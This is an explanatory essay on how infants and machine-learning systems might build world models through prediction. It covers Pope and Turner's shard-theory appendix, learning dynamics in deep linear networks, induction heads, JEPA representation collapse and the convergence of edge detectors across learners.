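# Learning a world model by prediction, in infants and in machines

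## The claim that a baby learns about the world by predicting

In predictive learning, a brain or machine predicts what its senses will deliver next, compares the prediction with what arrives, and changes itself to make later predictions more accurate. Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers have proposed that this is a large part of how a newborn comes to know that objects are solid and continue to exist when she looks away. On this view, she needs no lessons or rewards to learn this, because she can check each prediction against what she senses next.

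*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 essay by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, is about how people come to want what they want. An appendix gives a short version of the claim that babies learn about the world by predicting, told as a story about a baby. According to a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, the pair built on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own input, and on reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards. The appendix covers how a baby forms some picture of the world before it starts wanting things, which Pope and Turner need to explain because people mostly want things in the world.

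### The baby's first predictions

In this account, a baby is born with a brain whose fine wiring is largely random, so nearly all its predictions about the next moment are wrong. The easiest way to improve is to predict that nothing will change. This works rather well because, for a baby lying still in a cot, what it sees, smells and feels against its back stays roughly the same from one moment to the next, and its arms mostly stay where they were.

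At the same time, the visual part of her brain starts to form edge detectors, groups of cells that respond where light meets dark along a line. In a simple example of how this helps her, a row of ten points has five dark ones (0) followed by five bright ones (1). Random guesses between 0 and 1 give an average squared error of about 0.33. If nothing moves, predicting the next picture by copying the last one gives an error of zero. If the border between dark and bright shifts by one point, copying gets nine points right and one wrong, for an error of 0.1. A learner that detects the edge can describe the whole row by the edge's position, which is the only thing that changed.

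Most of the remaining error comes from movement, much of it the baby's own. When her eyes jump or somebody picks her up, the whole picture shifts at once. So she learns to detect that her head is accelerating or that her eyes are about to jump, and to predict that the edges will reappear, shifted by a matching amount. In the row of ten points, the error falls from 0.1 to zero, apart from whatever comes into view at the side. She has now learned that turning her head moves her view but not the room.

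Once a baby has a circuit that works out which way her head is moving, other circuits could use its output to predict where a voice will seem to come from, or to decide whether the mobile over the cot moved or she did. Pope and Turner argue that learning one circuit that serves two predictions is easier than learning two versions of it, and that this pushes the learner towards general-purpose circuits.

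An infant can also easily get better at predicting the effects of her own movements. When her brain sends a command to lift an arm, it can use a copy of the command (an efference copy) to predict where she will feel and see the arm a moment later. Pope and Turner take this to be the start of a model of herself. The developmental roboticist Yukie Nagai had already made a similar argument in a peer-reviewed paper, *Predictive learning* (2019), which proposed that an infant comes to recognise her body as the set of signals whose prediction error drops almost to zero with practice. Other people stay moderately predictable. Toys switch between these two levels of predictability, since a rattle moves with her hand only until she lets go.

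The baby then learns rules of thumb about how simple objects move, and gets better at recognising and following those objects. Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa and out at the other end. A learner that keeps track of the ball's position while it is hidden avoids the large prediction error that a learner that forgot the ball would make when it reappeared. Psychologists call this ability object permanence. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a common test in which a glass of water is hidden behind a board, and the board is pushed towards the glass and keeps moving as though the glass were not there. Many six-month-olds are surprised, and almost all children understand object permanence by the age of one.

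Pope and Turner say the timeline is invented, and they use it to illustrate the kind of process they have in mind. Their claim would therefore be weakened only slightly if infants turned out to follow objects well before they predict their own arms. It would be weakened much more if infants knew about hidden objects before they had seen enough to learn about them, or if machines trained in the same way on the same sort of input never learned about them.

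### What the words mean

*Predictive loss* is a number that measures how far a prediction of the next or hidden input was from the actual input. It is large, for example, when someone going downstairs in the dark steps onto a stair that isn't there. Nagai writes the error at the next moment as e(t+1) = s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1), where s is the sensory input and ŝ is the predicted input. Since s contains many signals at once (points of light, sounds, touches), each with its own error, a common way to get a single loss is to square the errors and average them, as in the row of ten points. Learning changes the learner so that this loss falls.

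In *self-supervised learning*, the data themselves supply the right answers. For example, a reader can cover the last word of a newspaper sentence, guess it, and then uncover it to check. In older methods, by contrast, people label thousands of pictures "cat" or "dog" before a machine can learn from them.

A *circuit* is a group of connected units, in a brain or an artificial network, that together carry out one identifiable computation. It is like a thermostat, whose sensor, switch and wire do one job inside a building full of other wiring. The baby's edge detectors and her head-movement detector are both circuits.

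A *world model* consists of an internal representation of the hidden state and a rule for how that state changes. The hidden state is the set of facts that determine what comes next but are not given directly in the input, such as where a ball is while it is behind the sofa. Someone who knows their kitchen can cross it in the dark, and can also work out what would happen if they put the plug in the sink and left the tap running. A photograph of the kitchen is not a world model because it shows the layout but not how things change.

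*External reward* is a signal, separate from the sensory stream, that marks outcomes as good or bad. Examples are pocket money for a tidy room, food for a hungry animal, and the score in a video game.

Loss and reward are both numbers that drive learning, but a loss compares a prediction with what arrived, while a reward scores the outcome itself. Suppose a baby who prefers warm milk expects cold milk. If the milk is cold, her loss and reward are both low, and if it is warm, both are high. The loss also gives the learner more information. When the prediction is a picture, each point has its own error, and the sign of that error shows whether the guess was too bright or too dark there. A reward is one score for the whole outcome, so the learner has to find out which of its many actions earned it.

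The distinction between prediction and reward is less clear once the learner can act. Nagai describes reducing an error either by changing the predictor to fit the world or by acting so that the world fits the prediction. She suggests that imitation and early helping come from acting. For example, an infant who watches an adult reach for a toy and fail had predicted that the adult would get it, so she removes the mismatch by handing it over. Used this way, prediction error partly serves as a reward. In Pope and Turner's story, the loss only corrects predictions, and a separate reward system chooses what to do.

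### Where the idea comes from

Most of this account of how babies learn predates 2022. Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, argued in the 1860s that seeing depends on unconscious inference, in which the mind works out the probable causes of ambiguous signals without noticing that it does so. According to *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, this turned a question about the mind that Kant had treated as one of justification into one for natural science, with inferences as operations that experiments could study.

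In *The Facts in Perception*, his 1878 Berlin address, Helmholtz said that sensations are signs of things, not images of them. Red does not resemble anything in a berry. But the same kind of cause produces the same kind of sign, so the order among the signs follows the order in the world. If a kind of berry makes red pigment and sugar as it ripens, the red colour and the sweet taste will always appear together. He also held that people discover what their own nerve impulses do by trying again and again, as adults still do when they learn a foreign sound or teach themselves to move their ears, and that the way our impressions change when we move marks them as impressions of things in space. This is close to the baby's step with her head and eyes. Helmholtz did not have a learning rule that would turn repeated attempts into better predictions.

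Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, gave the idea of a model in the head its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He divided thinking into three steps, which are translating outside events into symbols, deriving other symbols from them, and translating the result back into events. He saw the same steps in Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but adds up oscillations the way the sea does. Craik defined a model as any physical system whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the original do. An organism that carries "a 'small-scale model' of external reality" can try out alternatives inside its head, just as an engineer can find out whether a bridge will hold without building it and sending a train across. Craik warned that every model must break down somewhere. His chapter is mostly about the uses of such a model.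 He explains the growth of the ability by its survival value and writes very little about how an individual infant would acquire a model.

Predictive processing holds that predicting input is central to how the brain works. In its best-known computational version, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher layers of a model visual cortex predict the activity of the layers below, and the lower layers pass up only the errors. Nagai notes that units in this model came to respond much like the simple cells of real visual cortex, which detect edges. *The origins of time*, a 2025 review of brain recordings from infants, calls the framework particularly influential in infancy research. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review of early sensory experience, uses it to interpret a large body of studies and finds much of that work compatible with it. This compatibility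 is weak evidence, since researchers can usually describe almost any sort of learning as the correction of some prediction. The framework also tends to start from a mind that already holds expectations, which leaves open where the first one came from. Pope and Turner propose that the first expectations are noise and that the first useful one is that nothing will change.

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot, made the case for general readers in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He proposed that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does much the same thing everywhere, storing sequences of patterns and using them to predict what comes next. In one of his examples, somebody moves the handle of your front door an inch while you are out. You would notice as soon as you reached for it, which suggests that your brain had been predicting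 where it would be. Pope and Turner refer readers to this book for the full defence of their assumption that the brain learns by prediction.

Meanwhile, people had begun to build such learners. Jeffrey Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, fed a small artificial network simple sentences one word at a time and trained it to predict the next word. Its internal activity came to separate nouns from verbs, and living things from lifeless ones, though nobody had labelled either. Large language models are trained on the same task at a vast scale. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope compared this training with the brain's prediction of its senses, treating text as the sensory environment. He said that most cognition in both comes from prediction, with a little reward learning to direct it, and he counted the resemblance as evidence about the brain. It is some evidence, but the match is less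 surprising because engineers have borrowed freely from brain science. Newer systems predict video instead of text, which is closer to the baby's situation. Quanta Magazine reports that one of them, Meta's V-JEPA, learned from ordinary videos and shows something like surprise when objects behave impossibly.

### The argument in six premises

Taken apart, the claim that a baby learns about the world by predicting it rests on six premises.

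1. The learner starts mostly unstructured. The connections that will later hold its knowledge are random in detail, so specific knowledge has to come from experience.
2. The senses supply a constant teaching signal. Every moment of input is the right answer to an earlier prediction.
3. Learning strengthens the circuits that lower the loss.
4. Learning finds the widely useful circuits reliably, in one learner after another, and reuses them for new predictions.
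5. What accumulates is a world model, and not just a heap of tricks for guessing the next input.
6. None of this needs external reward.

The premise that learning starts unstructured does not mean that the mind is a blank slate, though people often hear it that way. *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* (revised 2026), by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its output at the start is no more useful to the animal than chance. The genes may still fix the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex. The brainstem and hypothalamus do not, and he credits them with whatever useful behaviour a newborn shows.

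An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. One of his arguments is that a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify what each one connects to. That seems a good reason to expect random connections at the finest scale, at least in the cerebellum. It is a weaker reason to think that the cortex starts with no built-in knowledge, since a small amount of well-placed structure might have a large effect.

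Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him. He counts Hawkins on his side. On the other side he puts psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, and anyone who thinks evolution in effect pretrained the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that newborn vision is already partly organised and that hearing, smell and touch work at birth, which suggests a more orderly start than the "blooming, buzzing confusion" William James described in 1890. Some of this may have been learned in the womb. Either way, the premise depends on the word "mostly", and it is unclear how much of the rest would hold if babies start with more built in. A baby with some built-in knowledge of objects could still learn nearly everything else by prediction.

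The teaching signal is the least controversial part of the claim. By Byrnes's count, a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds of input without having to do anything to get it.

The premise about reward applies only to building the model. Pope and Turner still need reward to explain why a child who understands the world wants one thing in it more than another. Byrnes makes a similar division. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, summarises his view as one system that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that sets the goals and sends the reward signals that shape the learning. Those signals complicate the premise, because if rewards affect where a baby looks, they also change the data she has to predict.

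The most doubtful step is probably the one from good predictions to a world model. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that training a language model to predict the next piece of text keeps only what helps with that prediction, so if a simpler shortcut works well enough, the network will probably learn the shortcut and never build a world model. The same worry applies to a baby, who can predict well by guessing that nothing will change, as long as she lies still. For her to learn a world model by predicting, her input has to keep producing errors that no shortcut can remove, as when the ball comes out from behind the sofa.

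## How falling prediction error decides which circuits form

In Pope and Turner's story, the baby picks up one useful circuit after another, and the order needs no plan. Each time a prediction is wrong, learning slightly changes every connection that contributed to it, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. These changes add up fastest in circuits that reduce error often and by a lot, so those circuits tend to form first.

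### How an error changes a connection

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers usually train such networks by gradient descent. After an error, a computer works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the loss, and by how much. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, with larger steps for weights that affect the loss more.

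The smallest network that could hold a head-motion detector has two weights in a row. A signal x is 1 when the baby's head turns and 0 when it is still. It passes through an incoming weight a to the detector, and from there through an outgoing weight b to a prediction of how far the picture will shift. The prediction is a · b · x. Suppose that the real shift is always 1 when the head turns, and call the error e. Gradient descent then changes the weights by

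Δa = λ · e · b · x

Δb = λ · e · a · x

where λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. While the head is still, x is 0 and neither weight changes, so the circuit learns only at moments when it could have helped. A larger error causes a larger change. Each weight's change also depends on the size of the other weight, because a good detector is useless while nothing uses its output.

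For that reason, learning starts slowly. If both weights start at 0.1 and λ is 0.1, the first prediction is 0.01, and the first turn of the head raises each weight only to about 0.11. After ten turns the prediction has reached 0.06. It passes 0.5 on the 24th turn and 0.9 on the 34th. The prediction changes little for a long time, and then most of the learning takes place within about fifteen turns.

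If the head turns in 15 of every 100 moments, 24 turns take about 160 moments. A circuit that helps in only 4 of every 100 moments needs about 600 moments to make the same progress, and one that helps once in 10,000 moments needs about 240,000. A larger error also speeds up learning. If each turn shifted the picture by 2 instead of 1, the prediction would get halfway to its target after about 14 turns instead of 24.

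It is unclear whether brains do anything equivalent. Under the best-known rule for connections between real neurons, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection tends to strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and to weaken if it fires just after. If a neuron in the balance system regularly fires just before a neuron in the visual system, the connection between them strengthens, and activity in the balance system comes to predict activity in the visual system. But this rule has no error signal and works on one connection at a time. In gradient descent, the change to the incoming weight a depends on the outgoing weight b and on an error further along. A brain would need to get that information back to the incoming connection, and real connections mostly carry signals one way.

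Neuroscientists have proposed several ways around this. In Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex, separate units carry the errors between neighbouring layers, so each connection can use a nearby error. In the standard account of the cerebellum, a dedicated nerve fibre signals errors, and connections that were active just before the signal become weaker. Circuits would form in the same order as in Pope and Turner's story as long as connections changed more where errors were frequent and large, and quite different mechanisms could produce that pattern.

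### Which circuits come first

Suppose that in 100 moments of a baby's day, nothing changes in 80, the baby's head turns in 15, an object moves by itself in 4, and something unpredictable happens in 1. Each moment she predicts wrongly would count as one error, and at first she would get them all wrong.

| What the baby can predict | Errors left | Errors removed by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | |
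| That nothing will change | 20 | 80 |
| The effect of head turns | 5 | 15 |
| The movement of objects | 1 | 4 |

All three circuits start growing at the same time, because every error leads to corrections in whichever connections were active when it occurred. But the head-motion circuit receives 15 corrections in every 100 moments and the object-motion circuit receives 4, so the head-motion circuit gets past its slow start much earlier. The unpredictable moment also causes corrections, but they point in a different direction each time and largely cancel out, so no circuit forms for it and its error remains.

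With a real picture the gap would be wider, because the loss adds up the errors at every point. Suppose the picture has 100 points, a head turn makes the no-change prediction wrong at 30 of them, and a rolling ball makes it wrong at 3. Over the same 100 moments, head turns cause 450 wrong points and the ball causes 12. A baby whose brain learned this way would spend a long time learning to predict the effects of her own movements before she learned much about how balls move.

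The loss doesn't depend on how much an event matters to the baby. If she comes near a hot oven door once in 10,000 moments, predicting that it will burn removes one error in 10,000, the same as predicting any other equally rare event. A learner that only lowers its average error would learn about the oven very late. Children often learn that it burns from a single touch, so something besides average prediction error must drive that learning. Perhaps pain makes the brain change its connections more than an ordinary error would.

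### Why one circuit comes to serve several predictions

For a simplified kind of network, the deep linear network, there is an exact theory of how much easier it is to learn one shared circuit than several copies. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studied these networks, which have several layers of weights but whose units only add up their inputs, with no thresholds or other nonlinearities. The two-weight chain above is the smallest example.

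In a larger network, many inputs are linked to many outputs. The theory sorts these links into separate patterns, each joining a group of inputs to a group of outputs with a strength s. If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the time to learn a pattern is about

t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate and ε is the small strength at which the pattern starts. The logarithm changes slowly, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. A link twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

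If one detector serves n predictions and its link to each has strength c, the strength of the whole pattern is the square root of the sum of the squares, or c√n. Suppose the baby's head-motion detector helps equally with four predictions, such as where the edges will go and where a voice will seem to come from. With c = 1 and ε = 0.001, a separate detector for each prediction takes 6.9τ to learn, while a shared detector takes 3.8τ, a little over half as long.

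The square root arises because the weights leading into and out of a shared detector speed up each other's growth. The incoming weight receives corrections from all four predictions, so it grows four times as fast as it would with one. Each outgoing weight receives corrections only from its own prediction, so it grows at the ordinary speed. The overall speed is the square root of 4 × 1, or twice the ordinary speed.

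*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) examines networks that contain both a shared route and separate routes. The routes compete to remove the same errors. The shared route learns faster, and once it has removed an error, none remains to train the others. In the paper's networks, signals could enter through any of M input channels and had to reach any of M output channels. The most widely shared route reliably dominated once training covered about 40 per cent of the possible pairings, and the network then handled pairings it had not been trained on. The result also held for images of handwritten digits. With the digits rotated in 100 ways and the answers rearranged in 100 ways, training on about 40 per cent of the 10,000 combinations gave near-perfect results on the rest.

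This worked only when the weights started small. Networks that started with large random weights also learned the combinations they trained on, but they did so by combining the random responses they already had, and they failed on new combinations. So the size of the starting weights matters as well as their randomness, and the premise that learning starts unstructured leaves this out. The researchers also made the task easier by setting in advance which channels were open at each moment, which a baby's brain would have to learn.

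The same theory bears on how children learn categories. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, trained a linear network to predict the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network separated animals from plants first, and only later birds from fish and trees from flowers, because the difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the properties. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. For a while the network predicted that salmon can fly, because it had learned that a salmon is an animal but not yet that it differs from a canary. Children make similar mistakes, such as saying that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them.

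They also found a threshold below which a category never forms. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 possible features and a middling level of noise, a group of 40 objects sharing 40 features just clears it. A much smaller group does not, however long the network trains on those data.

The order also depends on depth. In a network with a single layer of weights and no detector in the middle, the theory gives a learning time of τ · ln(s / ε). This is almost the same for strong and weak links, so the network learns everything at about the same time, without sudden jumps. A linear network also cannot do everything that a brain or a modern AI system does. In the 2013 simulations, a nonlinear network learned in much the same order as the linear one, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem. For brains, the result about sharing is less secure than the one about order, because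 it relies on errors from several predictions reaching the connections into the detector they share.

### Induction heads

The best-studied circuit that forms during prediction training is the induction head, a small circuit that copies patterns in language models. These models are transformers, networks that receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict the next one. An attention head is a part of a transformer that compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information forward from those that match.

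*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks the induction circuit, which continues patterns that have already occurred in a text, through the training of 34 transformers. In the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, for example, the model receives the end of "Dursleys" as two tokens, "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "leys". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" carries the record "urs". The induction head then searches for a token whose record matches the current token, and copies it. Since this rule works for any pair of tokens, it also works on random sequences the model has never seen.

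Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing how well it predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a passage. Early in training the gain was below 0.15 nats, a unit of loss. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there, in models of many sizes. At that level, the correct 500th token gets, on a typical passage, about one and a half times the probability of the correct 50th token. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. For the largest models, this period fell within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training.

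The new circuit made some predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in that paragraph, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models became worse at predicting "Potter" because the circuit predicted "Dursley" again. The circuit still formed because text repeats itself often enough for the gains to exceed the losses.

Things that happen together need not cause each other, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. A one-layer transformer cannot build an induction head, because the circuit needs two heads in sequence, and one-layer models never gained much from earlier text. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could match on the previous token, one-layer models learned to benefit from earlier text, and models with more layers did so sooner in training than before. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and in those with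 only attention heads, almost all of the gain from earlier text disappeared. These experiments are strong evidence that induction heads cause the gain in small models. For large models, they had only correlations, sometimes from as few as 15 snapshots of training, and another mechanism that formed in the same period could explain part of the gain.

The sudden rise fits the two-weight chain. Each of the two heads is nearly useless without the other, so progress is slow until both have formed, and then it is fast. The circuit is also reused, since the same head completes all kinds of names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues found heads that also continue patterns when the earlier case is similar rather than identical.

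*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes later experiments on what the data must contain for these heads to form. The researchers varied how often a pair of tokens recurs and how reliably the same second token follows the first. These are close to the two quantities in the baby's case, how often a circuit could help and how much it helps when it does. Where both were high, induction heads formed even when the researchers changed the overall mix of common and rare tokens. Where both were low, by most measures the heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as words are in real languages. When the tokens did not depend on each other, one test found no induction heads while others did. This is still unexplained, but it may mean that a different mechanism can do the same job.

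### Learning in the order of use

If circuits form according to how often they help, a learner with thousands of small skills to learn should pick them up roughly in order from most used to least used. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) based a theory of why larger networks do better on this idea. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each either learned or not. The average loss is then a sum over skills, with each skill adding its frequency multiplied by the loss it would save if learned.

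They tested this on an invented problem with 500 subtasks. The network was given 100 binary digits and had to say whether the number of ones among three of them was odd or even. The subtask determined which three. The tenth most common subtask came up about 25 times less often than the most common one, and the hundredth about 630 times less often. The loss on each subtask stayed flat, dropped suddenly and then stayed low. Since the drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. Networks that were too small, or trained on too little data, never learned the rarer subtasks.

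Michaud and colleagues examined how a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights predicted individual tokens in real text. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to a single prediction. The theory also assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, as in the two-weight chain.

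*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) questions this assumption, which usually makes the loss fall more slowly over training than it does in practice. In a rival "Domino model", networks learn skills one after another, with some starting as soon as others finish, and the predicted loss curves look closer to published results. Networks would then learn rare skills sooner than their frequency alone suggests, though the order of skills would be much the same. For some distributions of skills, both models predict that adding weights to a network would hardly help, which is clearly wrong.

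*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) presents a harder problem for the simple account. Vakalis ran experiments in which she knew exactly what each network needed to represent. In one, a network could learn a fact either from a single picture or from changes over time, and each source was enough when the other was unavailable. She measured how much the loss would rise without each source and predicted that the network would rely on the one whose removal would raise it more. When she reversed which source that was, the network still used the single picture. Near the point where changes over time were just becoming usable, training runs that differed only in their random starts gave different results.

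So one circuit can form instead of another that would reduce the loss more. A possible reason, which Vakalis does not claim, is that whichever circuit is easier to start removes the error first, leaving little to train the other. Which circuit forms would then depend on how quickly each gets started as well as how much error it can remove.

### What the learner has to predict

A circuit can only form if something the learner has to predict depends on it. In another of her environments, Vakalis gave each sequence a hidden number that set how strongly each value depended on the one before. A network could work out the number by keeping a running statistic, but this would have lowered its next-token loss by only about 0.3 per cent. The network never learned the number in this setup, but it did when she added a small extra output that had to predict the number itself, with the same data and amount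 of training. She describes this result as exploratory.

She also varied how many separate things a network had to predict, while adding all the errors into one loss. With one independent prediction, the network learned one of the hidden facts about its environment, with two it learned two, and so on up to four. This supports the idea that rich sensory input helps a learner, since a baby has to predict far more than four things at once. It also means that a learner may not learn a fact that is irrelevant to all its predictions, however large its brain.

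The most direct choice for a system that learns from video is to predict every pixel of the next frame. The video supplies the correct answers, and the learner cannot alter them. But each pixel counts equally, so a patterned wall counts for more than a small ball in front of it. Squared error also rewards blur. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to be at either of two pixels in the next frame. A pixel with the leaf has value 1, and an empty one has value 0. Guessing one position gives an average squared error of 0.5 per pixel, because half the guesses are wrong at both pixels. Predicting a grey 0.5 at both gives an error of only 0.25, even though that frame never occurs.

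Masking hides patches of a picture, or most of a later picture, and the learner must predict what is hidden. Copying the previous frame then works less well. The learner can still fill in a blank wall from the surrounding patches, but to fill in half a cup it must have learned something about cups. The Zero-shot World Model, a predictor trained on recordings of children's lives, also uses masking. If the loss is still the error at each hidden point, fine texture and unpredictable details still count heavily.

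A third kind of system predicts its own internal description of what comes next. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another part predicts the list for the next picture, or for a hidden part of the same one. The encoder can leave out details such as the flicker of leaves, so the predictor does not have to predict them. Yann LeCun calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Meta's video model V-JEPA is an example.

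In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver, LeCun and colleagues (2026) stacked up to four such predictors, each looking about twice as far ahead as the one below. They tested what each level represented by fitting simple readouts to its activity. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, every level kept the robot's position, but the details of its quickly swinging legs faded at the higher levels. In a simulation with a dot that sometimes jumped to a random place, the higher levels lost track of the dot. A learner that has to predict further ahead therefore represents different things, even from the same pictures. The effect was weak in simulations where the fast and slow parts of the scene moved at similar speeds.

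### Collapse

A learner that predicts its own descriptions can make perfect predictions without learning anything about the world. An encoder can do this by turning every picture into the same list of numbers, which brings the loss to zero, just as someone graded on predicting tomorrow's entry in their own diary could get full marks by writing "nothing happened" every day. Researchers call this collapse. It cannot happen when the target is the raw picture, because the learner cannot change the target. It would be a risk for a brain in which one region predicts the activity of another and both are free to change.

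Engineers have several ways to keep a network from giving different pictures nearly the same description. Some methods also train the network to give clearly different descriptions to different pictures. Others treat the predicting and predicted sides differently, for example by letting corrections flow through only one of them. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, notes that deep linear networks can model this kind of training well, although in some cases it does not amount to gradient descent on any single quantity. So a system can learn useful things without steadily reducing one overall loss, even though the idea of falling prediction error assumes such a reduction. A third group adds a penalty when the descriptions bunch together. The penalty in H-JEPA checks whether the descriptions of many pictures are spread out in a bell-shaped cloud.

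That penalty stops the encoder from giving every picture the same description, but the encoder can still collapse in a subtler way, by describing only the background. Suppose that each video shows a robot arm in a different room. The encoder can ignore the arm and give each room its own list of numbers, with the lists distributed as the penalty requires. The room does not change during a video, so the predictor only has to repeat the last description. The prediction error is then zero and the penalty is satisfied. Zhang and colleagues proved that no penalty can exclude this if it depends only on how the descriptions are distributed, without regard to time.

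They also proved what makes it attractive. Take the best possible predictor for a given encoder. Its average error is always at least as large as the variation in the next description that would remain for somebody who knew the complete present state of the world and the action just taken. If z is the description, then

smallest possible error ≥ E[Var(z at the next moment | present state, present action)] ≥ 0

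where Var is the remaining variation and E is the average over moments. The error can be zero only if the present description and the action together completely determine the next description. A description of the room passes this test. If a description includes an arm that sometimes slips, or a dot that jumps at random, it has to pay for the unpredictable part. An arm that moved exactly as commanded would also cost nothing, so the theorem does not say that the encoder must drop the arm. Which of the zero-error descriptions a network ends up with depends on how training proceeds.

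Zhang and colleagues trained models on DROID, a large collection of real videos of people operating robot arms in many different rooms. In one such model, about 75 per cent of the variation in the descriptions lay between recordings, compared with 28 per cent for a simulation in which the scene barely changed. They then had the models plan arm movements and scored them against a human expert's, with 100 per cent for an identical path and 0 for an arm that stays still. Without further help, one setting of the model reached about 8 per cent at best, then fell far below zero as training continued. By then, its predictions were nearly independent of what the arm did.

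Adding a second prediction did help. The model had to work out from two successive descriptions which action had led from one to the other. An encoder that ignores the arm cannot do this, so its loss stays high. With this addition the score was about 31 per cent. Rewarding descriptions that change over time needs no record of the actions, but none of the models trained that way did reliably better than an arm that stays still. A baby could use the second prediction too, because her brain has a copy of the commands it sends to her muscles. She could learn to work out from what she sees which movement she has just made, and she would then have to represent her own arm.

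The training target can determine which of several dots a network represents. Zhang and colleagues use their theorem to explain an earlier experiment by Vlad Sobal and colleagues, in which networks watched three dots: one that stayed still, one that moved on command and one that moved at random. The experiment measured the error of a simple readout in locating each dot, where guessing gives an error of about 0.24. When a network was trained to predict its own next representation, the readout located the still dot with an error of 0.07 but did no better than guessing on the moving ones. When a network was trained to infer the action, the readout located the commanded dot with an error of 0.04 but could not locate the still one.

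## Whether different learners arrive at the same circuits

Two networks that watch the same three dots can end up representing different dots if one has to predict its own next description and the other has to infer the action. Pope and Turner's story depends on learners agreeing more than this. They present their baby as typical, so other babies, and perhaps other animals and machines, should find much the same circuits when they get much the same input.

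*Convergence* means that learners trained separately arrive at the same kind of circuit or representation. People use the word for three different claims:

- The same features appear, so that units in both learners respond to the same things in the input.
- The same computation appears, so that both learners get from input to prediction by the same steps.
- The same order of learning appears.

Two learners can represent the same feature but compute it differently, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz clock both show the hour but keep time in different ways.

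If very different learners arrived at the same circuits, the world and the training objective would have to determine most of what a learner ends up with, and details such as its size or starting weights would matter little. Researchers could then study a network and expect much of what they found to hold for infants. If they didn't, a network that learned about hidden objects would show only that such learning is possible. Induction heads are a promising case, since they formed in the same early stretch of training in language models of many sizes. But those models were all transformers learning from text, so they were similar learners to begin with.

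### Edge detectors

Each edge detector responds to edges at one place and angle. A very small one could multiply the brightness of four neighbouring points by −1, −1, +1 and +1, then add the results. An evenly lit wall gives a total of zero, however bright it is. Two dark points followed by two bright ones (0, 0, 1, 1) give 2.

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and they later found them in monkeys. Artificial networks that learn from photographs nearly always develop similar edge detectors in their first layer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that the early layers of separately trained image networks are more interchangeable than the later ones.

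So the same feature does appear in very different learners. The trouble is that it appears under very different objectives too. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that edge detectors arise from sparse coding, which describes each picture using as few active units as possible. A common way to write the cost is

cost = Σ (picture − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where each φᵢ is a feature, aᵢ is how strongly the code uses it, and λ sets the price of using features at all. The left-hand sum runs over the points of the picture. In the row of ten points with five dark (0) and five bright (1), a code with one feature per point needs five active features. A code that has the feature "bright from the middle onwards" needs one. With λ at 0.1, both describe the row perfectly, but the first costs 0.5 and the second costs 0.1. Natural scenes are full of outlines, so features shaped like edges keep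 the cost down, and Olshausen and Field's features came to look like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found.

Sparse coding is closely related to prediction, although it doesn't predict the next picture. The left-hand term of its objective compares a reconstructed picture with the real one, much as Rao and Ballard's model does. Training with labels is less closely related to prediction. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was trained only to name what was in a photograph, and its first layer also learned many edge detectors.

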